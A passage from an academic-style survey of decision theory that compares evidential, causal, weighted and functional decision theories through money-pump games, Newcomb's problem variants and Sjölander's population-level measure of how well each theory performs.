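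A defender of EDT can reply that a follower of EDT would have avoided the loss if she could have committed in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that followers of CDT can't commit in advance either, yet they do better. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* rejects the example itself, arguing that Wells's description fits four different decision problems and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all of them. It also presents a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up worse off.

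Weatherson thinks Wells's example succeeds but acknowledges that not everyone is convinced. He also offers a signalling game in which EDT foreseeably does worse than some versions of CDT. Conitzer's *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (2015) describes a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about someone who may wake more than once without remembering it, in which a follower of EDT is guaranteed to lose. The argument requires that her choice on one awakening can be evidence of what she would do on another, even if her information on the two is different but symmetric.

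### Whether a mixture is safer

A weighted theory has both weaknesses. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's game, buying a box has an evidential value of −$0.25 and a causal value of at least $0.50, so the agent buys if w, the weight on evidential value, is below 2/3. If the seller raises the prize from $3 to $3.80, she still gains 5 cents per sale on average, and anyone with w below about 0.95 buys. By moving the prize closer to $4, she can profit from anyone whose w is less than 1.

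Once the agent in Wells's game has seen the light, paying for the box has an evidential value $333 higher than not paying and a causal value $3,000 lower, so she pays if w is above 0.9. If the box costs only $1,000, she pays if w is above 0.3, and in that case she would also pay a $900 fee to avoid looking at the light. With a low enough price, the scheme takes money from any agent whose w is above 0. An agent who gives the two values equal weight would lose money to both schemes, whereas a follower of EDT or CDT would lose money to only one.

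Everitt and colleagues define a sequential form of CDT in which the agent treats her future acts as interventions too, so on Monday she expects to profit from Tuesday's purchase and refuses to pay the $0.20. She avoids the certain loss, but if she can open the box as soon as she buys it, she still buys one and loses $0.25 on average. If she has to wait a day to open it, her purchase counts as evidence in the formula and she refuses to buy.

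Huber's proposal to condition on interventions uses the same probabilities as CDT, so it leads to the same purchase. Stern's requirement that all options be equally likely does not prevent the purchase either. If the seller is equally likely to have predicted each of the three options, each box contains money with probability 2/3 and seems worth $1 more than it costs. Stern could say that a buyer whom the seller can predict is not making a genuine choice, but then his theory does not recommend any option to the buyer.

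FDT does better. If the buyer's procedure returns "buy the left box", the seller has probably predicted this and left that box empty, so the buyer should refuse to buy. In Wells's game, the best rule is to look at the light and take the box for free whatever it shows. But if the seller bases the prediction on a trait like eye colour, which does not depend on the buyer's procedure, FDT recommends buying a box, as CDT does.

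### Describing the problem differently

A recommendation should not depend on how we divide up the possibilities. EDT meets this requirement. If we split a state K into K₁ and K₂, for example by adding whether it is raining, then

P(K | a) × u(a, K) = P(K₁ | a) × u(a, K₁) + P(K₂ | a) × u(a, K₂)

because u(a, K) is itself the average payoff over K₁ and K₂, given the act. The total stays the same however finely we divide the states.

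Many versions of CDT replace P(K | a) with P(K), the probability of the state before the agent takes her act into account. The choice of states then matters. In Newcomb's problem with a 95% reliable predictor, we could use the states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong".

| | Predictor right (0.95) | Predictor wrong (0.05) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | £1,000,000 | £0 | £950,000 |
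| Both boxes | £1,000 | £1,001,000 | £51,000 |

With these states, the causal formula gives the same values as EDT and recommends taking one box. If the states are instead "the million is there" and "the million is not there", taking both boxes is worth £1,000 more. A causal decision theorist will reject the states in the table because the agent's choice affects whether the predictor is right. Lewis therefore required each state to specify fully how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, considers it an advantage of EDT that it doesn't need such requirements.

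*Decision and foreknowledge* gives a version of CDT that needs no special set of states. For each possible world, this version identifies the world that would result if the agent performed the act, then averages the values of the resulting worlds. It still requires causal information in another form, because one has to know which world would result.

The version of CDT that uses do(a) relies on a graph in the same way. If we delete the twins' shared disposition from the graph and Ada acts first, her causal reason to cooperate changes from −1 to +0.28. A weighted theory therefore has the same problem. Under such a theory, Ada should cooperate in the full model only if w is above about 0.78, but in the reduced model she should cooperate whatever w is. Huber's proposal has this problem too, because it also relies on a causal model.

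Adding a variable for the agent's own state of mind can also change the recommendation. Khan examines a theory in which an evidential reasoner repeatedly updates on her own inclinations until her act is no longer evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem, she ends up taking both boxes however we model the updating. In another case, a traveller knows that Death has probably predicted whether she will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and is waiting for her in the city he predicted. Fleeing has a small disadvantage of its own. Khan shows that what she should do here can depend on exactly how she updates, so the theory does not always reconcile EDT with CDT.

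When a theory evaluates whole plans, its recommendations can depend on decisions that seem irrelevant. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT in which the agent follows the plan she would have committed to before her first decision. Suppose the predictor examines her on Friday and she chooses between the boxes on Saturday. Under this theory, she should take both boxes if Saturday's decision is her first. But if she also decided on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, she should take only one, because a commitment on Thursday would have influenced the prediction. FDT avoids this problem because it does not evaluate plans from the date of the first decision. However, its recommendations depend on which arrows we draw from the procedure, as the psychopath's button example showed.

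### Imposing a theory on a population

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* points to a variable that CDT usually leaves out, the agent's own decision function. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, includes such a variable to compare how well different theories perform.

Sjölander's framework uses structural equations, each with a random term for everything the equation leaves out. An agent is one particular set of values for these random terms. The variable D is the decision theory she follows, and M is her model of the world, which may be wrong. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow a theory d, perhaps through education. The theory's score is E[U(d)], the average payoff that would result.

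He defines EDT and CDT using averages for the whole population, and adds personal decision theory, in which each agent chooses the act that she believes would give her the highest payoff. He proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory if

- followers of each theory have correct beliefs about the quantities that the theory tells them to compare
- a theory affects people's payoffs only through the acts it leads them to choose

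Under the same assumptions, CDT scores at least as high as EDT. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% abstaining, and each person gets 1 for the act that suits her and 0 for the other. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average payoff is 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory, each person does what suits her and the average is 1.

This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. In personal decision theory, an agent with correct beliefs knows exactly what payoff each act would bring, and nobody can do better than to choose the best act with that knowledge. The theory's advantage over CDT comes from this extra knowledge. Sjölander notes that there is little point in distinguishing causal from evidential value for an individual agent, because her payoff from an act is the same whether she chooses it or someone imposes it. An agent who knew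 the payoff of each act would therefore make the same choice under EDT or CDT. Ada, for example, would know what Bea was going to do and would defect under either theory.

In Newcomb's problem, the assumption about payoffs fails if the predictor can detect which theory someone follows, perhaps from her eye movements or brain activity. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. Followers of CDT gain the small sum x, but their chance of the large sum z is lower by Δ. CDT therefore scores higher than EDT only if

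Δ < x/z

With prizes of £1,000 and £1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, Δ is 0 and CDT scores £1,000 higher. If Δ is 0.3, EDT scores £299,000 higher. Sjölander adds that a theory under which people choose at random can score higher than both. For example, if the predictor predicts whichever act is more likely, people who take both boxes 49% of the time get £1,000,490 on average.

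### When to take one box and when to take two

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, also argues that the answer depends on how the predictor works. He describes realistic versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor uses statistical patterns in people's histories and examination results. Such predictions could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, but not nearly perfect. The participants have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and Neal argues they should take both.

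Neal thinks that nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate each participant's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, a participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and wants the real person to get as much money as possible. Taking one box then has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put in the million, so it gains £500,000 on average and costs only £500 on average. CDT therefore also recommends taking one box. Neal compares the prisoner's dilemma to a separate, simpler problem that he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem. He thinks CDT is right about both, so he recommends defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

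If Δ is 0.3 and the predictor does not use simulations, EDT scores much higher on Sjölander's measure, but Neal would still recommend taking both boxes. They disagree because Neal is advising someone whose boxes are already full or empty, while Sjölander is advising a policy-maker who can still influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that even under CDT, someone who has not yet met the predictor should pay to commit herself to taking one box.

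### Whether the measure is neutral

Sjölander's measure applies the same test to every theory, but imposing a theory on everyone also changes what other people do. If both twins follow EDT, they cooperate and get 2 each. If both follow CDT, they defect and get 1 each. But if the policy-maker teaches only Ada, Bea still cooperates half the time, so Ada can expect 2 from defecting and only 1 from cooperating. EDT therefore scores higher when the policy-maker teaches everyone, while CDT scores higher when she teaches one person. Sjölander's framework assumes that agents act independently, and he leaves interactions between them for future work.

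Measuring a theory by teaching it to everyone also rewards cooperation between people whose choices are not correlated. If strangers in a prisoner's dilemma all follow the rule "always cooperate", they get 2 each, although neither EDT nor CDT gives any of them a reason to cooperate. The measure shows which theory would be good for a population to adopt, but it doesn't follow that each member has reason to act on that theory.

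If we instead compared people who already follow different theories, a theory could score well because of who follows it. Wells imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which an observer puts in the million for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tended to follow a theory that recommends taking one box, that theory would look successful even though everyone would gain £1,000 by taking both. Sjölander's measure avoids this problem because teaching people a theory doesn't change their eye colour.

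This standard works by setting the theory from outside and counting everything that changes as a result, much as an agent who follows FDT sets her procedure's output. FDT therefore does well by it when predictors and twins respond to the procedure. A weighted theory can't beat both EDT and CDT in a choice between two acts, because it always agrees with at least one of them. It can beat both over a series of problems, but whether it does depends on the stakes, as with the agent who smoked when w was 0.1.

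It also matters when the policy-maker imposes the theory. If she does so after the predictor has filled the boxes, Δ is 0 and CDT always scores £1,000 higher. A causal decision theorist can therefore teach her students to take one box and still take both herself when she faces the predictor.
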